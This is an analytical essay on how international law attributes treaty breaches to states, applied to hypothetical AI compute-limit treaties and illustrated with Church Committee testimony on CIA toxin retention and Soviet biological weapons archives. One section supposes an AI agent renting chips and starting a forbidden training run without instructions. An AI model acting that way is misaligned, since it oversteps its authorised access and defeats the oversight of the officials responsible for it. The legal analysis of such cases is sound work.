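State ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's acts the state's. The tribunal that Iran and the United States set up to settle claims between them did not attribute an Iranian state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because it found that the state had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result. Treaty partners accusing a state-owned AI firm would want evidence of state direction, such as the firm's board minutes and its letters from the ministry.

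### How much control is enough

Courts disagree about how closely a state must control a group before the group's acts count as the state's own. The leading case concerned American funding and support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua's civil war in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for all their violations of the laws of war. To establish responsibility for those violations, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, and the contras' heavy dependence on American help was not enough.

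In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the war international. The judges required only "overall control", meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the force's operations as well as financing and equipping it. They reasoned that members of an organised group obey its chain of command, so a state that controls the group as a whole need not have ordered each act. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a case-law page of the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, reprints the passage of the judgment that gives this reasoning.

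The International Court kept to its own test in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's suit against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, and concluded that the killings were not acts of the Serbian state. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, defended overall control against this ruling, arguing that case law and state practice support it for organised groups. He had been one of the *Tadić* judges, so he was not a neutral commentator. The Commission had pointed out that the tribunal faced a different question, because it was judging individuals and deciding which laws of war applied.

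Suppose a defence ministry provides most of a laboratory's income, supplies its chips and has a seat on its board. Under the effective control test, treaty partners would need evidence that the ministry directed the forbidden run. Overall control looks easier to prove, but the *Tadić* judges meant it for groups organised like an army. For individuals and other groups, they still required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards. Under either test, the partners would therefore probably have to look for an instruction about that run. The choice of test would matter more if a government worked through a militia that used forbidden AI weapons.

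Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards, if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court found that the seizure was not at first an act of Iran. The occupation became one once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to prolong it to put pressure on the United States. The Commission adds that verbal approval alone is not usually enough, since governments often praise acts without accepting responsibility for them.

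### What a state owes when a company acts alone

Even when a company's conduct does not legally count as the state's, the state may have broken a duty of its own by failing to prevent it. Under this duty, called due diligence, a government's efforts and knowledge do count. In 1923, gunmen in Greece murdered members of an international commission that was marking the Greek-Albanian border. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch and try the culprits. A government that did everything possible to prevent a crime can therefore still fail in its duty by not trying to catch the culprits.

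The 1949 *Corfu Channel* case shows how a court can establish what a government knew. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. The International Court of Justice never found out who laid the mines. It held that Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines, but that Britain could rely on circumstantial evidence because it had no access to the area. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and observers on the coast could have seen the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania must have known, and held it responsible for giving no warning. It applied the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

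International law requires a government to act on what it knows about private firms, and a court may infer what it knew from what it could see. A government that collected hourly electricity data from every large data centre would struggle to claim that it had not noticed a huge training run. It could make that claim more easily if it collected no data, so a test based only on knowledge would reward governments for not monitoring.

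Later rulings require more of states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The International Court held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor both public and private operators. It also had to assess the risk of serious cross-border harm before the work began. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the two countries' joint river commission in time, but not that it had failed to protect the river. By the same standard, a strict licensing law without inspectors would not be enough to meet a state's obligations under an AI treaty.

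The most useful ruling for an AI treaty is probably the 2011 advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A private company can explore the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has to "ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Chamber read "ensure" as a duty to make the best possible efforts, not a guarantee. The sponsor must have laws and administrative measures in force, and a contract with the company cannot replace them. More dangerous activities require greater care, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves. But a sponsor that has met these duties is not liable for damage the company still causes. The Chamber recognised that victims might then go without compensation, and suggested a trust fund to cover such cases. If an AI treaty said that each party "shall ensure"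 that no company exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, it might similarly require only that states make their best efforts to prevent this.

The Chamber also held rich and poor sponsoring states to the same general standard, because companies would otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest. AI laboratories could do the same, since they can rent computing power in many countries.

In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases. It advised that a state can break its obligations by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction, whether or not those emissions are themselves acts of the state. The state's licences for fossil fuel exploration and its subsidies can form part of the failure. Under this reasoning, a government that gave a laboratory cheap electricity and a building permit, but never checked what the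 laboratory trained, would have a weak defence.

Neither advisory opinion is binding, and the rulings since 2010 concern the environment. Courts could extend them to AI fairly easily if a treaty obliged states to control private conduct. Without such a treaty, the duty mostly concerns harm to other states, so a training run that harmed nobody abroad would probably not breach it. Boutin derives further duties from human rights law and the laws of war. She argues that governments must regulate private AI developers where necessary to prevent violations, and that a company's international structure does not excuse a government from doing so. She adds that a state buying military AI must ask its supplier how the system was developed, because wilful blindness is no defence.

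### Clauses that settle the matter in advance

These general rules apply unless a treaty provides otherwise, and the Commission expressly allows for states that give a specific undertaking or guarantee. Such an undertaking could be especially important for AI. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, compares AI research with genetic engineering in 1975, when scientists agreed among themselves to defer the most dangerous experiments. Almost all of those scientists worked at public institutions and were confident that their colleagues would respect a halt. AI research is more scattered and competitive, so he expects that states will need to enforce its prohibitions.

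Governments have handled private conduct in several ways in earlier agreements.

| Clause | Whose conduct it covers | What the state must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | State agencies and private bodies active in space | Answer for the activity itself, and authorise and continually supervise private bodies |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | Anyone on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control | Take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent forbidden work |
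| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | People and firms on its territory, and its citizens abroad | Pass criminal laws, set up a national authority, and report its measures to the treaty organisation |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Adopt and enforce laws against them, protect materials, and control exports |

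Only the Outer Space Treaty holds a state responsible for private activity in the same terms as for its own. In 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US regulator had refused permission. The company later paid $900,000 to settle with the regulator. If its satellites had broken the treaty, the United States would have had to answer to other states despite the refusal. Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI makes every private breach a breach by the state or holds the state responsible only for poor supervision.

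A similar clause in an AI treaty would remove most arguments about who controlled a laboratory. Governments would also have to accept a risk they could not fully manage, because rocket launches are few and visible, whereas a run on a thousand chips could take place in an ordinary commercial building. Some governments might refuse to sign, and others might become less willing to report violations they found, depending on the penalty.

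The Biological Weapons Convention requires its parties to prevent violations but lets them decide which measures are necessary. It gives other states no regular way to check whether they have passed the necessary laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because each state must pass criminal laws and tell the treaty organisation what it has done. Proving that a state lacks a law is much easier than proving that it has a hidden weapon. However, a state can have an excellent law and still never prosecute anyone under it.

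Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every member of the United Nations, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. It defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That wording might cover an official who traded in forbidden material on his own account. His government would then have a duty to stop him, as well as being responsible for his official acts. A Security Council resolution could in theory also bind countries that refused to sign an AI treaty, though the United States or China could veto it.

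### Four forbidden training runs

Suppose the invented country has signed a treaty under which the parties may not train models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP and must take reasonable steps to stop companies from doing so. The treaty has no clause like the one in the Outer Space Treaty that makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space.

If an army unit trains a forbidden model, the country has broken the treaty. The unit belongs to the state and used its computers, so Articles 4 and 7 apply even if the president had forbidden the run in writing. The other parties may demand that the run stop and that the country give assurances that it won't happen again. They may reasonably make a political choice to respond more mildly if the president cooperates.

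A run by a state-owned firm is harder to judge. The firm counts as separate from the state unless it was exercising public powers or the government used its control over the firm to make the run happen. If managers started the run to beat a competitor, the state would probably be responsible only for any lack of diligence. Such a lapse may be easier to prove than with a private firm, because a ministry that owns a company can usually inspect its accounts and dismiss its directors. A ministry that never used these powers would have a weak excuse for not knowing about the run.

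If a private laboratory carries out a forbidden training run unnoticed, the run is not the state's act. To establish a breach, the other parties would have to show that the government neglected something a reasonable government would have done, such as licensing large data centres, inspecting them or following up a warning. A court would expect a government to notice a run on a hundred thousand chips sooner than one on a thousand. If the government had taken all these steps and the laboratory still deceived it, the state might not have breached the treaty, even though a forbidden model now existed.

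That result is the main gap in the general rules, and proving negligence closes only part of it. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that in the Bosnian case, the Court found Serbia in breach for failing to prevent the genocide of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. But it awarded Bosnia no money for this failure, because it could not establish that Serbian action would have prevented the killings. A negligent government could similarly argue that better inspections would not have caught the laboratory.

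A government that protects the laboratory afterwards adds breaches of its own. If the cabinet knows of the run and does nothing, the state is probably breaching its duty to stop it, as Iran breached its duty to protect the embassy even before approving the occupation. If the president turns the inspectors away, that is an act of the state, and it breaks any treaty duty to admit them. Letting the managers go unpunished may be another breach.

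Whether the original run becomes the state's own act depends on what the government does afterwards. Article 11 would not normally apply if a president calls the records a forgery, because that denies the run instead of acknowledging it. It might apply if the army took over the finished model and the government announced that it would keep it. Some past rulings treat an act adopted in this way as the state's from the beginning. If the government used the model in secret, treaty partners could argue that its conduct implied adoption, though the Commission requires adoption to be clear and unequivocal. The general rules therefore give a government a reason to deny both the run and any use of the model.

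### When an AI agent started the run

The articles were written with people in mind, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to software that acts without instructions. Some consider the question simple, at least for armies, because whatever an army does is the state's conduct, with or without AI. Boutin objects that attribution has always depended on something a person did or failed to do. If an operator only formally supervises a system that works too fast for him to follow, there may be no conduct of his to attribute to the state.

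She looks further back, to the people who decided to buy and deploy the system and set its limits. In an army or ministry these people are state officials, so the state remains responsible. If a defence ministry's AI agent rented chips and started a forbidden run overnight, the relevant act might be an official's decision to give the agent a budget and internet access without adequate controls. Treaty partners would not have to show that anyone wanted the run.

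Boutin also considers future systems so independent that no human decision explains what they did. A court could treat such a system as an agent of the state under Article 8, or apply the rule on disobedience in Article 7. She is wary of this because it would imply that software can be a legal actor, and she would rather keep people responsible for it. For an AI treaty, her first approach seems sufficient in most cases, since somebody has to give an AI agent access to money and computers.

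International law offers less help when a private company's agent starts the run. The company's decision to deploy the agent is private conduct, so the state is responsible only if it failed to regulate such agents with due care. The standard of due care is unsettled because few governments have experience of limiting what an agent may rent or buy. An agent run by a company in one country might also rent chips in a second country through an account in a third. Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link some AI systems to any one jurisdiction, but attribution requires reasonable certainty about who acted and their connection to the state.

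The country that hosts the chips can inspect the data centre, and the developer's country can regulate the company, so both may have duties. Each could claim the other was better placed to prevent the run. Some lawyers have proposed strict liability for military AI, under which a state would answer for the damage however careful it had been. Boutin thinks states should debate the idea, but it would require new rules.

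## Sworn testimony on the toxin the CIA kept after the President's order

Treaty partners need more than the rules of attribution to find out what a state's leaders knew about a breach, and the most direct evidence is officials' sworn testimony. In September 1975, a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church heard three days of testimony about a poison that the CIA had kept for five years after President Nixon ordered its destruction. The Church Committee published the transcript as *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976).

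Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, on 14 February 1970. Both decisions affected the CIA, which since 1952 had paid for work at the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Special Operations Division there held a stockpile for the agency's possible use. The Army destroyed nearly all of it in 1970, but some shellfish toxin went to a CIA storeroom in Washington. A search of the storeroom on 20 May 1975 found about 11 grams of the toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom.

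### Four accounts of one order

William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, reported what the agency's own inquiry had found. The other three witnesses below had been in the chain of command in 1970.

| Witness | Post in February 1970 | On the order to destroy the stock | On the toxin in the storeroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richard Helms | Director of the CIA | He and Karamessines agreed that the agency had to comply | Did not know of it, and thought the whole stock was at Fort Detrick |
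| Thomas Karamessines | Deputy director in charge of secret operations | He told Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the Technical Services Division, to end the programme and send anything in CIA hands back for destruction | Did not know of it, though he knew the division might hold small amounts |
| Nathan Gordon | Chief of the Chemistry Branch, under Gottlieb | He never received one | He and two colleagues accepted it and told no superior |
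| William Colby | In Vietnam, on loan to the State Department | The branch chief's own superior told him to have the stock destroyed | Two middle-ranking officers said they told nobody, including their immediate superior |

Helms, Karamessines and Gordon could all have been telling the truth. Helms gave the order orally to Karamessines, who passed it on orally to Gottlieb. If Gottlieb never told Gordon that the stock had to be destroyed, Helms and Karamessines would remember a clear order that Gordon never received. Gottlieb might have settled this, but he is not on the list of witnesses for the three days of testimony.

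Colby's account conflicts with Gordon's more directly. Colby did not name the branch chief, but Gordon held that post. Colby said the branch chief already had the toxin in Washington when his superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's material, and that he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin. In Gordon's account, nobody gave him such an instruction. He said he first went to Fort Detrick to end the project and left the stock for the Army to deal with as it liked. Some days later, he said, an Army project officer, whom he recalled as Charles Senseney, telephoned to offer him the agency's shellfish toxin before the Army destroyed it.

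Two sheets found with the toxin are dated 18 February 1970. Gordon thought the decision to end the project came on about 19 February, so if he remembered the date correctly, somebody had written up the toxin before the telephone call. But the sheets could have come from an inventory of toxins that the Special Operations Division made on 17 February.

If the director had forgotten to give the order, he would also have had a reason to recall giving it, and if the chemist had ignored the order, he would have had a reason to deny receiving it. Gordon's statement that he told nobody above him deserves more weight, because it left the blame with him and his two colleagues when he could have blamed Gottlieb. He accepted that blame when Church pressed him, though he may have been protecting his old superiors.

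Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's inquiry, told the senators that he had no evidence of a secret counter-order. The CIA gave its most sensitive orders orally, so a counter-order would probably have left no evidence. On the first day Colby testified that Gottlieb had destroyed records in November 1972 under an agreement with Helms. The next morning he corrected himself by letter, saying that the destruction had taken place in January 1973 and concerned the CIA's drug programme, and that he knew of no such agreement. He could not rule out that the destroyed files had included papers on the Fort Detrick project.

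The hearings established who claimed to have known, and tested some of those claims against documents and under hostile questioning. They could not settle what Gottlieb had told Gordon, because no written order or third witness to the conversation turned up.

### The draft memorandum

Documents were better evidence of what Gordon understood at the time. On 16 February 1970, two days after Nixon's announcement on toxins, he dictated a memorandum for Karamessines to send to Helms, titled "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents". He noted that the CIA's stock was not listed in Fort Detrick's inventory. He proposed moving it to a private research centre in Baltimore, for up to $75,000 a year, if Helms wanted to keep the capability. He added that the arrangements were already in place.

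Gordon testified that Gottlieb had asked for this draft and then decided not to send it. Karamessines and Helms swore they had never seen it. The CIA had only an unsigned carbon copy. Colby inferred that nobody had signed the original because the copy lacked the usual markings, but Senator Richard Schweiker pointed out that nobody had the original to check.

At the hearing Gordon defended keeping the toxin because he considered it a chemical rather than a biological substance, and because he thought the President's order applied only to the Defense Department's military programmes. But in the draft he had mentioned the President's decision on toxins and then listed shellfish poison among the CIA's stocks. When Senator Walter Huddleston confronted him with this, Gordon answered that he and his colleagues had "rethought the question" after the Army's offer.

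Neither reason was strong. The White House had announced that its decision covered toxins whether they were produced biologically or by chemical synthesis. When asked if the order applied to the CIA, Helms said "Certainly". Senator Walter Mondale complained that when the committee pressed Gordon on one defence, he fell back on the other. Gordon also admitted that he had never thought to ask the agency's lawyers. Chayes and Chayes argued that officials who dislike a rule tend to dispute its wording. Gordon's reasoning looks like an example, although he argued only with his own staff.

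### Five grams and eleven

Gordon said he had agreed to take 5 grams, the amount the Army had listed for the CIA for years, and learned only in 1975 that the storeroom held 11. Schweiker compared the inventories of February 1970, in which the CIA listed 5.2 grams at Fort Detrick and the Army listed 2.8 grams of its own. About 3 of the 11 grams appeared on neither list, and Colby could not say where the extra toxin had come from.

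The toxin was in two cans. According to Schweiker, one was labelled as 5 grams of CIA stock and the other as about 6 grams from a Public Health Service centre in Rhode Island. Gordon did not remember the labels, but he inferred that the Special Operations Division had sent its own toxin along with the CIA's. If so, Army staff had also evaded the President's order, in a way that left nothing at Fort Detrick for an inspector to find. Reuters' *Senate Select Committee on CIA Says Defence Department May Have Disobeyed Orders* (1975) reported that by 19 September the committee was saying the Defense Department might have disobeyed too.

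The extra grams are better evidence than anything the witnesses remembered, because anybody could weigh them. They make it hard to believe that Gordon's branch acted entirely alone, though they don't show who in the Army made the decision or whether that person's superiors knew.

### An order too secret to pass on

Nixon addressed his written decision on toxins, dated 20 February 1970, to the director of the CIA, among others. Church asked Helms why nobody had given it to the people who had custody of the toxin. Helms replied that it was classified secret and that the White House wanted such documents circulated very narrowly. He said he would have passed it to Karamessines but doubted that it went any further. Gordon, who was deciding what the President's order meant for the CIA, had not seen the written decision. He had learned of the policy from the Washington Post and had asked for copies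 of the press releases.

Gordon did not see the paper because it was classified, but that doesn't explain why nobody told him what was in it. Edward Schantz, who had worked on the toxin for the Army, told the Church Committee that he could not say he had seen the document, but that he had seen essentially the same statement "spelled out for us". The CIA could have explained the paper's contents to a branch of a few people in one short meeting.

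Gordon testified five years later that he would have decided differently if a directive had reached him through the proper channels. His claim is fairly plausible, though easy to make in hindsight, because he would have found it much harder to argue that the order was meant only for the military if the CIA had been on its address list.

### Why the toxin stayed hidden

Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the Fort Detrick project, and they wrote little down. This protected the project from foreign spies, but it also meant that almost nobody in the agency could have noticed that something had not been destroyed. Under this practice, which the CIA calls compartmentation, employees learn only what they need for their own work. Colby insisted that the rule did not apply to the director, but he did not know the project's code name and could not have asked for its files until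 somebody gave him a lead.

Helms said he gave oral orders "constantly", and he considered an agreement with Karamessines and Gottlieb "as good as writing it in letters of blood". Gottlieb told Karamessines that he had carried out the instructions, and neither Karamessines nor Helms asked for proof. Gordon's branch did not record the toxin when it arrived, and Gordon never took an inventory of the storeroom. According to the copy of Colby's statement released by the CIA, those who knew the project believed in 1975 that the Army had destroyed the whole stock, but the agency could find no record to confirm it.

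Senator Charles Mathias said that the Army had destroyed its agents and then repeated the procedure three or four times, much of it in public, to convince Americans and foreign governments. The CIA had no equivalent procedure because it expected Fort Detrick to carry out the destruction. Neither organisation's checks covered anything that left Fort Detrick beforehand.

The people who kept the toxin had little to gain from it, since the CIA did no research on it in five years and nobody asked for it. They seem to have kept it because of the labour that had gone into it. The former branch chief told the inquiry that it made no sense to destroy something so costly and difficult to isolate when there would be no future source. Stevens thought the technical staff "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". The audit model does not include this motive.

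A finished AI model has a similar appeal for the people who made it, because it may cost millions of dollars to train yet fits on a few storage drives. If a treaty required an intelligence agency to delete one, several engineers could keep a copy for reasons much like Gordon's. Hiding the copy would be easier than hiding the toxin, because the engineers could still delete the original in front of inspectors.

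Helms also did not recall mentioning the CIA's biological weapons to the White House study group that prepared Nixon's decision, and thought he would not normally have told such a group about a secret activity. He did not recall telling Nixon or Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, either. Nixon may therefore have ordered the stockpile destroyed without knowing that the CIA held part of it, in which case nobody at the White House would have thought to ask about that part.

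The toxin came to light because two directors kept asking staff to report questionable activities. James Schlesinger's 1973 order did not reveal it, and Colby repeated the request several times before an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project in late April 1975. Stevens said that staff who should have known about the programme still played it down at first, and that he did not press them as hard as he might have. Gordon testified that he would have listed the stock if the director had asked for an inventory in 1970, which, if true, means that one written question could have revealed it then.

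Helms called the affair "an aberration" that to his knowledge had happened only once, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. But he had not known about this case at the time. Colby, who had searched harder, told the senators he could not be absolutely sure that no other officer had hidden something. At least one of the people involved still worked for the CIA, and Colby had not yet decided on any punishment.

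### Whether the CIA broke a treaty

Church opened the hearings by saying that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the United States "had entered into a solemn international commitment" not to stock them except for very limited research. This overstates the commitment, because in 1970 there was only Nixon's own announcement, which Church later in the hearing called a unilateral initiative. The United States signed the relevant treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, on 10 April 1972. The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975 and gave its parties nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. The older Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of such weapons in war but does not deal with possession.

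Two legal arguments could support Church's claim, but both seem weak. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but Nixon's announcement reads more like a decision about American policy than a promise to other states. A state that has signed a treaty must also avoid defeating its purpose before it takes effect, but keeping a few grams that it could still destroy in time would hardly do that. Mondale was more careful, saying that somebody in the agency had violated the "spirit" of the convention.

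When the CIA found the toxin in May 1975, the United States still had seven months to comply with the Convention. The amount would have been hard to justify under the exception for peaceful purposes, since Colby conceded that it was more than research required. But medical researchers had asked for the toxin, and he was willing to give it to them if the committee agreed, which would have been a lawful way to meet the deadline. The case is therefore not a proven treaty violation, unlike the Soviet biological programme that continued under the same Convention, but it is good evidence that a small group can defy a president's order for years.

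If nobody had mentioned Fort Detrick that April, the toxin would still have been in the storeroom when the Convention's deadline passed on 26 December 1975. The United States would have been in breach because of a decision by three men in one branch of the CIA, while the president and the agency's director believed the country had complied. The Convention provides for no inspectors, so other governments would have had little chance of finding out.

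## Soviet archives on the military and three arms control treaties

The Soviet Union belonged to the same Biological Weapons Convention as the United States, but it ran an illegal weapons programme at dozens of sites, whereas the CIA had kept two cans of toxin. Historians can follow parts of the Soviet programme through papers that officials wrote for one another. These papers are in some respects better evidence than testimony, because the officials did not expect foreigners to read them and did not have to answer to senators. But they did expect their superiors to read them, and some officials lied to their superiors.

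Many of the papers come from Vitaly Katayev, who designed missiles before he joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974. There he helped run a working group called the Five, in which the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the government's military-industrial commission and the Central Committee's own departments prepared Soviet positions on arms control. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) catalogues his collection, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford University acquired in 2002, the year after he died. The collection covers three treaties that the Soviet Union broke or tried to evade, and the leaders' role was different in each case.

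### Biological weapons on the Central Committee's orders

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme therefore violated the treaty on the leadership's orders from the day the treaty took effect. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new agency, Biopreparat, which officials presented as a civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants could begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

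The leaders gave the order, but the idea seems to have come from below. Leitenberg names a few senior scientists, the army's Fifteenth Directorate and the military-industrial commission as the driving forces. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988, became one of the West's main sources on it after he defected in 1992. His book *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) reports that biologists whose field had been in political disfavour since Stalin's time proposed that the Central Committee revive toxin weapons with the help of genetic engineering. They argued that the Convention did not prohibit weapons based on compounds from the human body. This was wrong, since the Convention covers toxins of any origin, but the biologists got their funding. As Allison would have predicted, the leaders chose from options that organisations had prepared for them.

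Two American agencies may have given the Soviet leaders another reason to cheat. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, no other agency supervised the operation or knew about it until the National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, more than a year after Nixon's announcement.

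Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers he used do not mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because the earliest date from 1986, about fifteen years after the decision.

### Delays in destroying the stockpile

By November 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was discussing biological weapons under the name "special problems". Diplomats were negotiating a chemical weapons ban that would probably bring foreign inspectors to Soviet military sites. The Politburo therefore set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the biological stockpile and the equipment that filled the weapons. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990. Leitenberg finds that the destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

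The Soviet leaders had ordered the violation, and their officers then delayed and resisted a Politburo plan that would have scaled it back without bringing the country into compliance. The plan left the research and the production plants in place, so the Soviet Union would have had less to hide and could still have rebuilt its stockpile. Alibek, who by 1990 wanted to close production lines, estimated that Biopreparat could return to full capacity in three or four months if it kept its strains of bacteria and viruses.

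In 1990 a general at Gosplan, the state planning agency, complained to Alibek that Biopreparat had not proposed projects for the 300 million roubles in its budget. Alibek suggested civilian medical projects, and the general warned that he would never get any money with ideas like that. If Alibek's memory is right, planners were still pushing Biopreparat to expand more than three years after the Politburo decided to destroy the stocks.

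### The Foreign Ministry loses an argument

Diplomats answered foreign complaints without being officially told that the programme existed. According to Alibek and Handelman, an inter-agency commission at the Foreign Ministry was meeting almost monthly by 1989 to draft replies. The army and Biopreparat sent officers who introduced themselves as experts in biological defence. Many diplomats guessed the truth. Nikita Smidovich, who sometimes chaired the meetings, said he wasn't stupid and asked Alibek to be honest, but Alibek kept lying.

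Foreign complaints became harder to dismiss after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Soviet officials expected questions about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which had affected a neighbourhood downwind of a military laboratory. The government had always blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises the Katayev papers on the dispute that followed.

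On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 officials a draft resolution. It proposed telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military site, and that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet claim never to have had such weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

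Yazov cited past denials as a reason for new ones. The Foreign Ministry found this hard to rebut because its own diplomats had delivered most of those denials. Foreign governments were therefore dealing with the ministry that officially knew least and that gave way within a day when the army objected.

Katayev, who preserved much of the evidence of the cover-up, had supported it at the time. He and another Central Committee official commented that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

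### What Gorbachev knew

On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. According to Alibek and Handelman, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyayev, told them that their information might be wrong, that Gorbachev might know of the programme and not have told him, or that he and Gorbachev might both be unaware of it. He left out the possibility that he knew about it himself.

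The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter he had requested about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. He considers Gorbachev's role before that date unclear.

Leitenberg is much more confident. He says that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while he denied it to foreign leaders. Alibek and Handelman name Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, as the four senior leaders who knew everything. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme, name the same four. If they took the list from Alibek, it does not independently confirm his account.

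Alibek's knowledge of the Kremlin was mostly second-hand. A paper by CSWMD, a research centre on weapons of mass destruction at the US National Defense University, notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. The Politburo discussions that began in 1986 are better evidence for Leitenberg's view, because Gorbachev headed the Politburo. They make it likely that he knew of the stockpile years before Zaikov's letter. The discussions are weaker evidence that he understood the scale of the research or knew how far his generals were ignoring the timetable.

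The two readings no longer conflict after 15 May 1990, because by then Gorbachev had a written account of the biological weapons programme, though a slanted one. Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who said he didn't think it could be so but would check. President Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times by July 1991, while Gorbachev shielded the programme.

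Leitenberg suggests that Gorbachev didn't confront the generals because he was politically weak. During those months the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, was dissolving, Germany was reuniting, several republics were demanding independence, and Moscow was short of food. Gorbachev had also turned to the army and other hard-liners for support. This may explain why he left the programme running, but he also personally denied that it existed.

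Alibek describes how the government wrote its formal reply to the protest. Biopreparat drafted most of it. Kryuchkov, Yazov and others signed, but Shevardnadze would not, so Alibek took the document to Karpov. Karpov read it, said, "I know that none of what's written here is true," and signed it. A historian who found only the signed document would know that Karpov had approved it, but not that he thought it was false.

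The story depends on Alibek's memory, which is unreliable on dates. He puts the ambassadors' protest in late 1989, but notes by Alexander Bessmertnykh, another senior diplomat who received it, date it to 14 May 1990. People often remember a striking conversation better than the month in which it happened, so the error does not discredit the scene with Karpov, though it does make Alibek a poor guide to the order of events.

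### A decree with an extra paragraph

Alibek heard from a KGB colleague that Kryuchkov, the KGB's chairman, had advised Gorbachev to close the production lines because Pasechnik had already exposed the programme. Alibek agreed and eventually persuaded his superior, General Yury Kalinin, to let him draft a decree for Gorbachev to sign. The first of its four paragraphs would end Biopreparat's work on offensive weapons, and the last would separate the agency from the Ministry of Medical Industry, a change Kalinin had wanted. Kalinin sent the draft to the Kremlin and telephoned one of Gorbachev's assistants daily. The assistant told him that dozens of papers were arriving every day.

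On 5 May 1990, according to Alibek and Handelman, Kalinin showed Alibek the approved decree, which had a fifth paragraph instructing Biopreparat "to keep all of its facilities prepared for further manufacture and development". Alibek asked a colleague, Colonel Vladimir Davydov, whether he had added it, and got no answer. Kalinin told Alibek that he was taking it too seriously, and that "everyone gets to do what he wants to do." Alibek never established who wrote the paragraph. Kalinin is an obvious suspect because he had handled the draft, but someone at the Kremlin could also have written it.

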